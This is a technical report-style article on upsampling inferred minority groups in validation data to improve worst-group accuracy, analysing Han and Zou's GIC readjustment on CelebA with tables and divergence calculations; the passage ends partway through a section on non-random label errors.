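# Rebalancing validation data with inferred group labels, and its effect on worst-group accuracy

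## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the uses of validation data

Rebalancing validation data with inferred group labels is a step in some methods for training classifiers to work on rare kinds of examples as well as common ones. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into classes. Its developers train it on a training set, make choices about it using a separate validation set, and measure its performance on a test set. In many training sets, some cue usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of seabirds show the sea. A classifier that relies on the cue scores well on average but fails on examples where the cue suggests the wrong answer. Several corrections work well if somebody has marked these examples, but marking them is expensive and usually nobody has done it. Some methods therefore infer the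 marks, and a few of these use them to enlarge the rare groups in the validation data, then infer again or retrain on the result.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a standard example. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. The training set contains 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on these photographs. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of the blond men. The test set has just 180 blond men among 19,962 images, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every group in the training set, but its accuracy on blond men did not carry over to new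 photographs.

Hair colour is the class here, and gender is the *spurious attribute*: a feature that goes with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A *group* consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so CelebA has four groups. A *minority group* is a group that is small within its class, usually because its spurious attribute points to another class. Blond men are the only clear case in CelebA, since the non-blond images divide almost evenly between women and men. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. For a classifier f,

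WGA(f) = min over groups g of P( f(x) = y | (x, y) belongs to g ).

The network in this example came from *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training. ERM looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far each prediction is from the right answer. Every example has equal weight in this average, and blond men make up less than 1% of it.

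### The four benchmark datasets

Most research on the problem uses CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Some papers treat the eight identities separately and evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, so WGA scores for CivilComments are comparable only between papers that use the same grouping. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether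 the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), since these words are more common in contradictions.

The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Each percentage is a group's share of its class.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training set | Validation set |
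|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 (95.0%) | 467 (50.1%) |
| | landbird | water | 184 (5.0%) | 466 (49.9%) |
| | waterbird | land | 56 (5.0%) | 133 (50.0%) |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 (95.0%) | 133 (50.0%) |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 (51.7%) | 8,535 (50.8%) |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 (48.3%) | 8,276 (49.2%) |
| | blond | female | 22,880 (94.3%) | 2,874 (94.0%) |
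| | blond | male | 1,387 (5.7%) | 182 (6.0%) |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity | 148,186 (62.1%) | 25,159 (62.7%) |
| | non-toxic | identity | 90,337 (37.9%) | 14,966 (37.3%) |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 (41.7%) | 2,111 (41.8%) |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 (58.3%) | 2,944 (58.2%) |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 (83.7%) | 22,814 (83.1%) |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 (16.3%) | 4,634 (16.9%) |
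| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 (97.8%) | 26,949 (97.8%) |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 (2.2%) | 613 (2.2%) |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 (97.1%) | 26,655 (97.1%) |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 (2.9%) | 797 (2.9%) |

The Waterbirds validation set is already balanced within each class, whereas the other three validation sets have nearly the same proportions as their training sets. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it because a random fifth of such a small dataset would have held too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group. They could do this only because they generated the images themselves, and they warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set. As LaBonte and colleagues point out, a method that trains on the Waterbirds validation set gets balanced backgrounds without doing any balancing. Good results on Waterbirds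 are therefore weak evidence that a rebalancing step works, and CelebA is the harder and more realistic case.

### Three ways to balance groups

Suppose a class has 900 examples in its majority group and 100 in its minority group. *Subsampling* drops 800 majority examples at random and trains on the remaining 200. *Upsampling* keeps all 1,000 but draws each minority example nine times as often, so that each group makes up half of a training batch on average. *Upweighting* draws every example equally often but multiplies the loss of each minority example by nine, so that both groups have the same total weight.

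Papers use different names for these methods. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls subsampling "subsetting", and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for what this report calls upsampling.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation, since drawing an example nine times has the same average effect as counting its loss nine times. Subsampling also balances the data, but it behaves differently in practice. It discards information but avoids repeatedly training on a few minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues saw the difference when they balanced classes instead of groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting made WGA collapse over long training runs, which they attributed to overfitting on the minority group of the smaller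 class. Subsampling raised WGA on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds, where it cut the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the waterbirds and so reduced the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

Balancing groups requires group labels, and even with true labels it does not always improve worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group with equal probability, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI.

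### Last-layer retraining and deep feature reweighting

In a neural network classifier, a stack of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, called its features, and a final linear layer combines the features into a score for each class. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the stack fixed and refits the final layer on *held-out data*, meaning labelled examples that the first round of training did not use.

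*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains a model's last layer on held-out data balanced with *oracle group labels*, the true group labels supplied with the dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, carry it out as follows.

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM, without any group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
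3. Take the validation set, keep every example of its smallest group, and draw an equal number at random from each of the other groups. On CelebA this gives 182 images from each of four groups, or 728 out of 19,867.
4. Pass these examples through the frozen network and fit a logistic regression to the features that come out. A penalty on the size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
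5. Do this ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tune it by splitting the validation set in half, then refit the final layer on balanced draws from the whole set.

They argue that such a small dataset can be enough because ERM already learns the features that matter but gives them too little weight in the last layer. They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% match between bird and background. An ERM network reached a WGA of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 94.7% on the same grey images. The first network could evidently recognise the birds nearly as well, but gave the background too much weight on ordinary images.

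Papers differ in what they use as held-out data, and the difference matters for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain on the validation set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) instead holds out 20% of the Waterbirds training set, so the held-out data is as skewed as the training data. For the other three datasets, it uses half of the validation set. The paper also studies a variant that balances only the classes of the held-out data. This variant needs no group labels, but it often leaves the groups within each class as unequal as before.

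### Inferring group labels

The class of each example is known, so a method only needs to predict the spurious attribute to infer the example's group. Many methods start from the observation that an ERM model tends to rely on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes are informative about that attribute.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), applies the simplest such rule, which counts an example as part of the minority if an ERM model misclassifies it. JTT first trains a model for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each of these examples several times, with the number of copies tuned. Training of the first model has to stop early because a network trained for long enough fits every example and leaves no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked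 well when the first model was trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse with many fewer or many more.

Precision and recall measure the quality of an inferred minority label. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that belong to the minority group, and *recall* is the share of the minority group that the rule flags. On CelebA, JTT's error set had a recall of 94.7% for blond men and a precision of 9.4%. That precision is about ten times the share of blond men in the training data, but about nine in ten flagged images are still not of blond men. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is among the errors, and from their figures blond women make up about three quarters of the set. They suspect class imbalance is the cause. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a half-trained model misclassifies many of them whatever their gender.

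Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), looks for the split of the data across which a reference model's errors vary most. The reference model Φ is usually an ERM model, and it stays fixed. Each training example i has a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, where an environment is one of two subsets of the data. The loss in an environment is

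Rₑ(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ( w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

where N is the number of examples and w is a single number that multiplies the model's output. EIIL adjusts the probabilities to make the slope of Rₑ at w = 1 as large as possible. The slope is zero if the model's confidence already suits the environment, and large if more or less confidence would help. Imagine a reference model that looks only at the background of a bird photograph. In a subset where background and bird always match, the model is always right and should be more confident. In a subset where they never match, it is always wrong and should be less so. Creager and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with binary features, that this is the split that most strongly violates the condition they want a good model to satisfy, namely that its output should mean the same thing in every environment.

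On the real Waterbirds data, EIIL put most of the landbirds with water backgrounds and most of the waterbirds with land backgrounds in the same environment. Combining the two environments with the two class labels gives four inferred groups. For the much larger CivilComments dataset, Creager and colleagues used a quicker approximation, which separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, as JTT does.

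Both rules fail if the reference model does not rely on the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues showed this for EIIL by varying the share of wrong class labels in a set of coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour was the spurious attribute. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the recorded class better than shape did, ERM relied on colour, and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, ERM relied on shape, and EIIL did not find a useful split. A practitioner without group labels cannot easily tell which case applies.

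### Three uses of validation data

Validation data can enter these methods in three places, and rebalancing does something different in each.

One use of validation data is as *comparison data* for inferring the groups. GIC (Group Inference via data Comparison), which Han and Zou (2024) proposed in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, searches for an attribute that predicts the class in the training set but relates to it differently in a second dataset, usually the validation set. The method therefore depends on a difference between the two sets. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with a water background show waterbirds. In the validation set, only 22% do, the same share as for land backgrounds. (These percentages are based on the counts in the table above because the validation proportions in Han and Zou's appendix add up to 110%.)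 In CelebA the two sets barely differ. Among men, 2.0% are blond in the training set and 2.2% in the validation set, and among women the figures are 24% and 25%. Copying images of blond men in the validation set until they matched the 2,874 of blond women would create a difference, because 26% of the men in that set would then be blond. This rebalancing changes the data used to infer the group labels, and the hair-colour classifier need not train on the copies.

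In *retraining*, as in DFR, the validation examples enter the loss directly, and rebalancing changes how much each group counts in the fit. Wrong group labels cause harm by distorting this balance, since the class labels remain correct. If the group labels were as imprecise as JTT's error set on CelebA, upsampling the flagged blond images would mostly repeat blond women, who already dominate the class. The CelebA validation set also has only 182 photographs of blond men, and upsampling gives them more weight without adding variety.

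The remaining use is *choosing between models*, including when to stop training and which settings to keep. Group labels matter a great deal for this. JTT's WGA on CelebA was 81.1% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods and found that each method's WGA, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points when the validation set had no group labels.

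Changing the group sizes in the validation set has almost no effect on which model is selected by worst-group accuracy (WGA). WGA is based on each group's accuracy separately, so including ten copies of every photograph of a blond man doesn't change the score. The copies don't make it more reliable either. For a model that classifies 85% of blond men correctly, 182 photographs give a standard error of about 2.6 points, with or without copies. Group sizes matter only when selecting by average accuracy, because every group has equal weight in the average on a balanced set. Errors in the group labels, however, do change WGA. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an ERM model classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly. If half of the images in an inferred group of "blond men" actually showed blond women, and were otherwise typical, the model would appear to score 68% on that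 group.

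## Upsampling the inferred minority groups and inferring again: the procedure and its direct test

The only direct test of this step is in an appendix to Han and Zou's paper on GIC. They upsampled the inferred minority groups in the CelebA validation set and ran GIC again, and WGA rose by three points. This *readjustment* uses the labels GIC has inferred to change the group sizes in the comparison data, so its effect depends on how GIC uses that data.

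### How GIC finds the spurious attribute

A network Φ turns each input x into a list of numbers z = Φ(x), called features, and GIC fits a small classifier with weights w to these features instead of the raw inputs. The classifier's output s is a guess at the spurious attribute, such as "man" or "woman". Together, the known class y and s form the inferred group (y, s). For CelebA, Han and Zou used a standard image network as Φ, keeping its weights from general pretraining unchanged, and a single layer on top as the GIC classifier.

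Nobody tells this classifier which attribute to look for. Han and Zou choose w to maximise a weighted sum of two terms, one for the attribute's link to the class in the training set and one for the difference between the two datasets:

I(y; s) + γ · KL( P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s) ),

where the mutual information I(y; s) comes from the training set and γ sets the weight of the divergence. Han and Zou, in *DISK*, a short precursor of the GIC paper, had already used this kind of divergence between training and validation sets to assign spurious labels.

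The *correlation term*, I(y; s), measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about the class. Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so GIC uses a bound:

I(y; s) ≥ H(y) − H(y, s).

Here H(y) is the entropy of the class labels, which is fixed, and H(y, s) is the cross-entropy classification loss when s is used to predict y. Lowering that loss raises the bound, so the correlation term alone amounts to ERM on the features. A classifier could satisfy it by detecting blond hair instead of gender.

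The *spurious term* is there to prevent this. It compares the class shares at each value of s in the two datasets:

KL = Σₛ P_train(s) Σ_y P_train(y | s) ln [ P_train(y | s) / P_comparison(y | s) ].

The result is zero if the shares are the same in both datasets and positive otherwise. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats.

The slides for Han and Zou's conference talk contain a small example. The training set has ten landbirds on land and eight waterbirds on water, and the comparison data has six birds of each kind on each background. If s is the background, every bird on water is a waterbird and every bird on land is a landbird in the training set, but only half are in the comparison data. The divergence is therefore ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. If s is the kind of bird, it determines the class in both datasets and the divergence is zero. Background and kind of bird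 predict the class equally well in this training set, and only the spurious term differs between them.

In practice, GIC minimises H(y, s) − γ · KL. It rewrites the divergence as

KL( P_train(y, s) ‖ P_comparison(y, s) ) − KL( P_train(s) ‖ P_comparison(s) )

and estimates both parts with MINE, a technique that trains a small network to estimate divergences from samples. Han and Zou choose γ and the number of passes through the data without group labels. They start from γ = 10 and 20 passes, and reduce first the passes and then γ for as long as the cross-entropy rises and the divergence falls during training. For CelebA they settled on γ = 10 and 15 passes. Fitting the classifier and labelling the training set took just under nine minutes on one graphics card, once the features were ready, so a second run costs little.

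### Comparison data without class labels

GIC also has a variant for comparison data whose classes are unknown. It replaces the class with the features and maximises KL( P_train(z | s) ‖ P_comparison(z | s) ). Han and Zou prove that this quantity is a lower bound on the original spurious term. The proof splits the divergence of the pair (y, z), given s, in two ways:

KL(y, z | s) = KL(y | s) + KL(z | y, s)

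KL(y, z | s) = KL(z | s) + KL(y | z, s).

Each KL is the divergence between the training and comparison distributions of the quantities in brackets. Han and Zou assume that each group's features have the same distribution in both datasets, which makes KL(z | y, s) zero. Since KL(y | z, s) cannot be negative, KL(y | s) is at least as large as KL(z | s). They also assume that s adds nothing about the class once the features are known, so the difference between KL(y | s) and KL(z | s) is KL(y | z). As Han and Zou noted in the first version of the paper, the bound is tighter when the relationship between class and features is more similar in the two datasets.

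Readjustment itself needs the validation set's class labels, because it groups the examples by class and inferred attribute. The direct test used the labelled variant of GIC in both rounds.

### Why equal proportions remove the signal

If the training and comparison sets have the same group proportions, and each group looks the same in both, then any attribute that a classifier could compute from the features has the same relation to the class in both sets. The spurious term is then zero for every attribute, including gender and hair colour, so only the correlation term can distinguish between them. Han and Zou therefore describe GIC as reducing to ERM-based group inference in this case, as it does when γ = 0.

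They also write that the term is zero for a spurious attribute only when the two group distributions are the same, which is slightly too strong. Doubling the numbers of both blond and non-blond men in the CelebA validation set would change the group proportions, but it would not change the share of men who are blond or the term. An adjustment affects the term only if it changes the class shares *within* a value of the attribute.

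The benchmarks differ greatly in this respect. The table gives the spurious term for the true attribute, calculated from each dataset's group counts or shares. CMNIST consists of coloured images of handwritten digits. Han and Zou generated the synthetic data, a set of points in a plane, to illustrate the method.

| Dataset | Divergence between training and validation sets (nats) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1.9 |
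| Waterbirds | 0.37 |
| CMNIST | 0.19 |
| CelebA | 0.0002 |
| CivilComments | 0.00001 |

The spurious term has almost nothing to detect on CelebA and CivilComments, and a network that estimates divergences from samples could easily miss values this small. On CelebA, GIC's labels still gave a WGA of 86.1% with subsampling as the final step, compared with 78.5% for labels from an ERM model. Han and Zou conclude that a slight difference between the datasets is enough, but some of the advantage may come from other parts of the method, such as the fixed features or the short training of a one-layer classifier.

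In the first version of the paper, Han and Zou describe the shares of the four CivilComments groups as close between the training set (55.1%, 33.6%, 4.7% and 6.6%) and the validation set (55.7%, 33.1%, 4.7% and 6.5%). In the published version, they replace the shares with a ratio of majority to minority groups over 16 finer subgroups, which is 16.9 to 1 in the training set and 31.6 to 1 in the validation set, and present this as a more direct measure of the difference between the sets. But they trained GIC with the single yes-or-no attribute "mentions an identity", for which the shares are nearly the same in both sets. If this similarity is the problem that readjustment solves, CivilComments is the natural second dataset to try it on, but Han and Zou report no such test.

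### The readjustment, step by step

Han and Zou describe the readjustment in a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Train GIC with the training set and the original validation set.
2. Use the resulting classifier to predict s for every validation example, and combine s with the known class to get four inferred groups.
3. Upsample the two smallest inferred groups until each is as large as the second largest.
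4. Train GIC again, with the same training set and the enlarged validation set.
5. Use the new classifier to predict s for every training example, which gives new group labels for the training set.
6. Train the final classifier on the training set, balanced with the new labels. Han and Zou used subsampling in the direct test.

The copies made in step 3 affect the final classifier only through the labels in step 5.

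Upsampling suits this purpose better than subsampling because it keeps every distinct image. Balancing the CelebA validation set by dropping images would leave only 728. On CMNIST, GIC inferred colour much less accurately from 10 to 1,000 labelled comparison images than from 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled ones, so a small comparison set appears to be a serious handicap.

The procedure is also partly circular, because step 3 balances the classes within each value of the first-round attribute. If the first round found something other than gender, such as hair length, the enlarged set differs from the training set in how hair length relates to the class, so the spurious term favours hair length in the second round too. An improvement therefore depends on the first round being roughly right and on gender being easier to fit than the first round's particular mistakes.

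On CelebA, 91.7% of the images whose gender GIC got wrong showed women whom it labelled as men, typically women with short hair. Han and Zou acknowledge that these errors can fill the inferred group of blond men with blond women and make the imbalance worse when a method resamples by group. They make this point about the final classifier, but step 3 also resamples by inferred labels, so the same problem could arise there.

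### What the readjustment does to CelebA's divergence

The true group counts illustrate how large the effect could be, but Han and Zou used inferred counts, which they do not report. In the true counts, blond women and blond men are the two smallest groups, and non-blond men are the second largest.

| | Training set | Validation set | Validation set after upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 8,535 |
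| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 8,276 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 8,276 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 8,276 |
| Blond share among women | 24.2% | 25.2% | 49.2% |
| Blond share among men | 2.0% | 2.2% | 50.0% |

Each blond woman now appears about three times and each blond man about 45 times. With the enlarged set, the divergence for women is

0.242 ln(0.242/0.492) + 0.758 ln(0.758/0.508) = 0.132,

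and for men it is

0.0203 ln(0.0203/0.5) + 0.9797 ln(0.9797/0.5) = 0.594.

Women make up 58.1% of the training set and men 41.9%, so the spurious term for gender is 0.581 × 0.132 + 0.419 × 0.594, or about 0.33 nats. Before upsampling, the same calculation gives 0.0002 nats. The readjustment would bring CelebA close to the 0.37 nats of Waterbirds.

Most of the 0.33 nats comes from balancing the classes, however. Blond images make up 15% of the original validation set and half of the enlarged one. Suppose s were a coin flip, unrelated to anything in the photograph. Its two values would each have 15% blond images in the training set and 50% in the enlarged validation set, a divergence of about 0.27 nats. When the classes are exactly balanced within each value of s in the comparison data, the spurious term is

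KL = [ ln 2 − H(y) ] + I(y; s),

with H(y) and I(y; s) calculated on the training set. The part in brackets depends only on how unbalanced the training classes are and comes to 0.27 nats on CelebA. The mutual information between hair colour and gender adds the other 0.06.

This changes how the two terms of GIC work together. On the original validation set, the spurious term is close to zero for gender, for a coin flip and for hair colour itself. On the enlarged set, it is 0.33 for gender, 0.27 for a coin flip and still zero for hair colour. Enlarging the set therefore mainly discourages the classifier from just detecting blond hair. The correlation term has to rule out the coin flip, which it can do because a coin flip is independent of the class.

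The class balance would shift even if the group labels were quite inaccurate. Only 3,056 validation images show blond people, so the two smallest inferred groups are both blond as long as each inferred non-blond group has more than 3,056 images. Upsampling these two groups then raises the blond share. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the class labels alone, which are known without inference.

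### The experiment that motivated the step

Han and Zou tried the readjustment because of an earlier experiment with true group labels. In that experiment, they used the labels to build four comparison sets and trained GIC with each, keeping the CelebA training and test sets, the model and its settings the same. The last two columns are calculated from the group sizes in the slides for Han and Zou's talk.

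| Comparison set | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Blond share | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7,163 | 6,687 | 2,288 | 139 | 14.9% | below 0.0001 |
| C2 | 8,535 | 8,276 | 2,874 | 182 | 15.4% | 0.0002 |
| C3 | 8,535 | 8,276 | 2,874 | 2,874 | 25.5% | 0.09 |
| C4 | 2,874 | 2,874 | 2,874 | 2,874 | 50.0% | 0.33 |

C1 has the training set's group proportions at a tenth of its size, and C2 is the unmodified validation set. C3 enlarges the group of blond men to match the number of blond women, and C4 also cuts the two non-blond groups to that size. Han and Zou report that WGA and GIC's estimate of the divergence both rose as the proportions moved away from those of the training set.

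C4 has 11,496 images and C3 has 22,559, so the improvement from C3 to C4 cannot be due to more data. Both sets must also repeat each of the 182 photographs of blond men about 16 times. GIC evidently gained from the change in proportions, without any new photographs of the rare group.

C1 produced a higher WGA than ERM even though its divergence is almost zero, but its results varied more between runs than those of the other sets. Han and Zou suggest that the spurious term here pushes GIC at random towards either hair colour or gender, and that GIC usually ends up with gender because networks tend to learn a strong spurious correlation early. If so, readjustment should make GIC more consistent between runs as well as more accurate.

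C4 is the set most relevant to the readjustment because its class shares within each gender nearly match those of the upsampled set above. It shows what the readjustment could achieve if the first round's labels were perfect. However, the blond share rises from 15% to 25% and then to 50% along with the divergence, so the experiment, like the arithmetic, cannot separate the effect of balancing groups from that of balancing classes.

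### The direct test

The test itself replaced the oracle labels with GIC's own. On CelebA, with subsampling as the final step, Han and Zou obtained these results:

| | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 86.1 ± 2.2 |
| GIC with readjustment | 92.1 ± 0.3 | 89.1 ± 0.9 |

Average accuracy and WGA both rose, so the readjusted model did not improve on the rare group by losing accuracy elsewhere. The spread in WGA also fell by more than half, as expected if the spurious term in the first round was weak and erratic.

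The gain of 3.0 points is still modest compared with the noise. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the gain is a little over two standard errors, estimated from very few runs. If the 180 blond men in the test set were the worst group in both cases, the gain amounts to five or six more photographs classified correctly.

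The source of the gain is also unclear. The second round's minority labels may have been more accurate, but Han and Zou report precision and recall only for the labels from ordinary GIC, not for those from the readjusted version. They also report no control that upsamples validation examples at random, or that trains GIC twice and keeps the second model. A control that upsampled all blond images by the same factor would be even more useful, because it would balance the classes without using inferred groups.

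The comparison also covers only one dataset, CelebA, and one way of training the final classifier, subsampling. CelebA was a favourable choice because its original divergence is close to zero, which left the readjustment a lot of room to raise it. On Waterbirds, where the validation backgrounds are already balanced within each class, the same step would mostly enlarge the two waterbird groups. Subsampling also left room for improvement. On CelebA, ordinary GIC reached a WGA of 87.2% with upsampling and 89.4% with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, so changing the final step raised WGA as much as readjusting did. Han and Zou did not test whether the two gains are additive.

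Finally, the baseline relied on group labels. The 86.1% comes from a model that Han and Zou stopped early according to WGA on the validation set, calculated with true groups. Without this early stopping, the figure was 84.1 ± 2.9. Someone who has those labels could use them to rebalance the comparison data directly, as in C4, without inferring them. The readjustment remains untested in the case that matters in practice, where nobody has labelled any groups.

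### A two-round procedure that builds its own comparison data

Another appendix of the same paper describes a way to use an ERM model's mistakes to build a second dataset with different proportions when none exists. Han and Zou first tried this on the 30,000 training images of CMNIST. They trained an ERM model, then drew equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images to serve as comparison data. At a sampling rate of 1%, they drew 300 of each and left the other 29,400 for training. Because the misclassified images come largely from the minority groups, those groups make up a far larger share of the comparison data than of the training set. At a rate of about 10%, GIC inferred colour as accurately as it did with the real validation set.

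For Waterbirds and CelebA, they pooled the training and validation sets and split the result in half. They trained an ERM model on each half and used it to classify the other. They then drew the comparison data from the misclassified and correctly classified images, kept the rest for training, and ran GIC. In a second round, they chose the comparison data using GIC's inferred groups instead of the ERM model's mistakes, and ran GIC again. Like the readjustment, this second round uses inferred labels to change the proportions of the comparison data.

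The sampling is described ambiguously, as taking a fixed proportion, 50%, from each of the two sets. Taken literally, this would put half of the mistakes and half of the correct answers in the comparison data. Both parts would then have the same proportion of mistakes, and there would be no difference for the spurious term to detect. Taking an equal *number* from each set, as on CMNIST, would avoid this.

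With Mixup as the final step, WGA compared with the ordinary method as follows.

| Comparison data | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 72.2 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
| Unlabelled validation set | 71.7 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 0.0 |
| Built from the data in two rounds | 72.2 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 87.5 ± 0.7 |

The two-round procedure did as well as using the validation set on CMNIST and nearly as well on Waterbirds, but about two points worse on CelebA. The CelebA result is a little surprising because that validation set has almost the same proportions as the training set, so a comparison set built to differ should have helped GIC more. The pooling also changed the training data, so the shortfall may have other causes. Han and Zou report no results after a single round, so the contribution of the second round is unknown.

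### Later work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the readjustment or extended it to another dataset or final classifier. Later papers cite GIC mainly as a baseline. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for example, reports the original paper's scores for ordinary GIC with Mixup. It also marks GIC as using validation group labels for tuning and early stopping, whereas Han and Zou's main table places it among the methods that do not require oracle group labels.

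Other methods alternate between inferring groups and changing the data, but they change the training set. *AIA²* (2026) describes a loop for text datasets that finds groups of similar examples, generates new examples for the labels each group lacks, adds them to the training set, and finds the groups again in the next round.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) introduces the neural classification tree, the most similar method with results for each round. The tree starts with one node per class. After each round, it splits every node into the examples the model got right and those it got wrong, and the new nodes serve as inferred groups. The method then balances these groups and trains on them in the next round. On CelebA, for instance, each pass draws the same number of examples from every node.

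| WGA after | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18.6 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | 23.7 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 82.0 ± 5.4 |

The jump in the second round is weak evidence about readjustment, because the first round involves no inferred groups and is deliberately kept short on Waterbirds. The third round is more relevant because it infers groups again from a model already trained on rebalanced data. On CelebA, it lowered average WGA by four points and made the results much less stable. The inferred groups also became less complete. The node for misclassified blond images contained 73.3% of blond men after the second round, and the corresponding branch contained 60.3% after the third.

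Finer splitting may explain part of the decline, since the number of nodes doubles each time, whereas GIC's readjustment keeps four groups throughout. To limit the decline, Garg and colleagues stop adding rounds when accuracy on the inferred validation groups falls too far. On CelebA, this rule selected the second round in four runs out of five. Han and Zou stopped after one readjustment, and nobody has reported the effect of a second.

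## What theory says about rebalancing with imperfect labels

Upsampling an inferred minority group copies the majority examples wrongly included in it along with the true minority examples. For a single class, simple arithmetic shows how much the true minority gains.

### How label errors weaken rebalancing

Suppose a method flags a share f of a class as minority. Let π be the share of the flagged examples that truly belong to the minority (the precision), and ω the share of true minority examples among the rest. The true minority share of the class is then

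m = fπ + (1 − f)ω.

Now upsample the flagged examples until they make up a share q of the class. Copying changes neither π nor ω, so the new share is m′ = qπ + (1 − q)ω, and the difference is

m′ − m = (q − f)(π − ω).

The gain depends on how far the upsampling goes, q − f, and on how much higher the share of minority examples is in the flagged part than in the rest, π − ω. If the flags are no better than chance, π equals ω and upsampling produces no gain. Precision also limits m′, which approaches π as q approaches 1.

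The blond class of CelebA's validation set has 2,874 women and 182 men. In this table, a hypothetical method flags 80% of the men, and upsampling then brings the flagged images to half of the class (q = 0.5), as GIC's readjustment does. The error rates are assumed, not measured.

| Women wrongly flagged | Images flagged | π | ω | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 146 | 100% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 50.6% |
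| 5% | 289 | 50.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 720 | 20.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 10.9% |

Wrongly flagging one woman in twenty halves the final share of men, because there are 16 times as many women as men. Missing some of the men lowers it much less. If the method found every man but still flagged 20% of the women, the share would be 12% instead of 11%.

The factor q − f can also be zero. Based on the figures Liu and colleagues report for JTT on CelebA, the method's error set contains roughly half of all blond training images. Rebalancing so that such a set makes up half of the class would change almost nothing, and if a method flagged more than half, the same target would slightly reduce the number of men.

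### Errors that are not random

The formula treats all wrongly flagged women alike and all missed men alike, which is reasonable if the errors are random. In that case, the flagged men are typical of blond men in general, the wrongly flagged women only dilute the flagged group, and more upsampling can offset part of the dilution.

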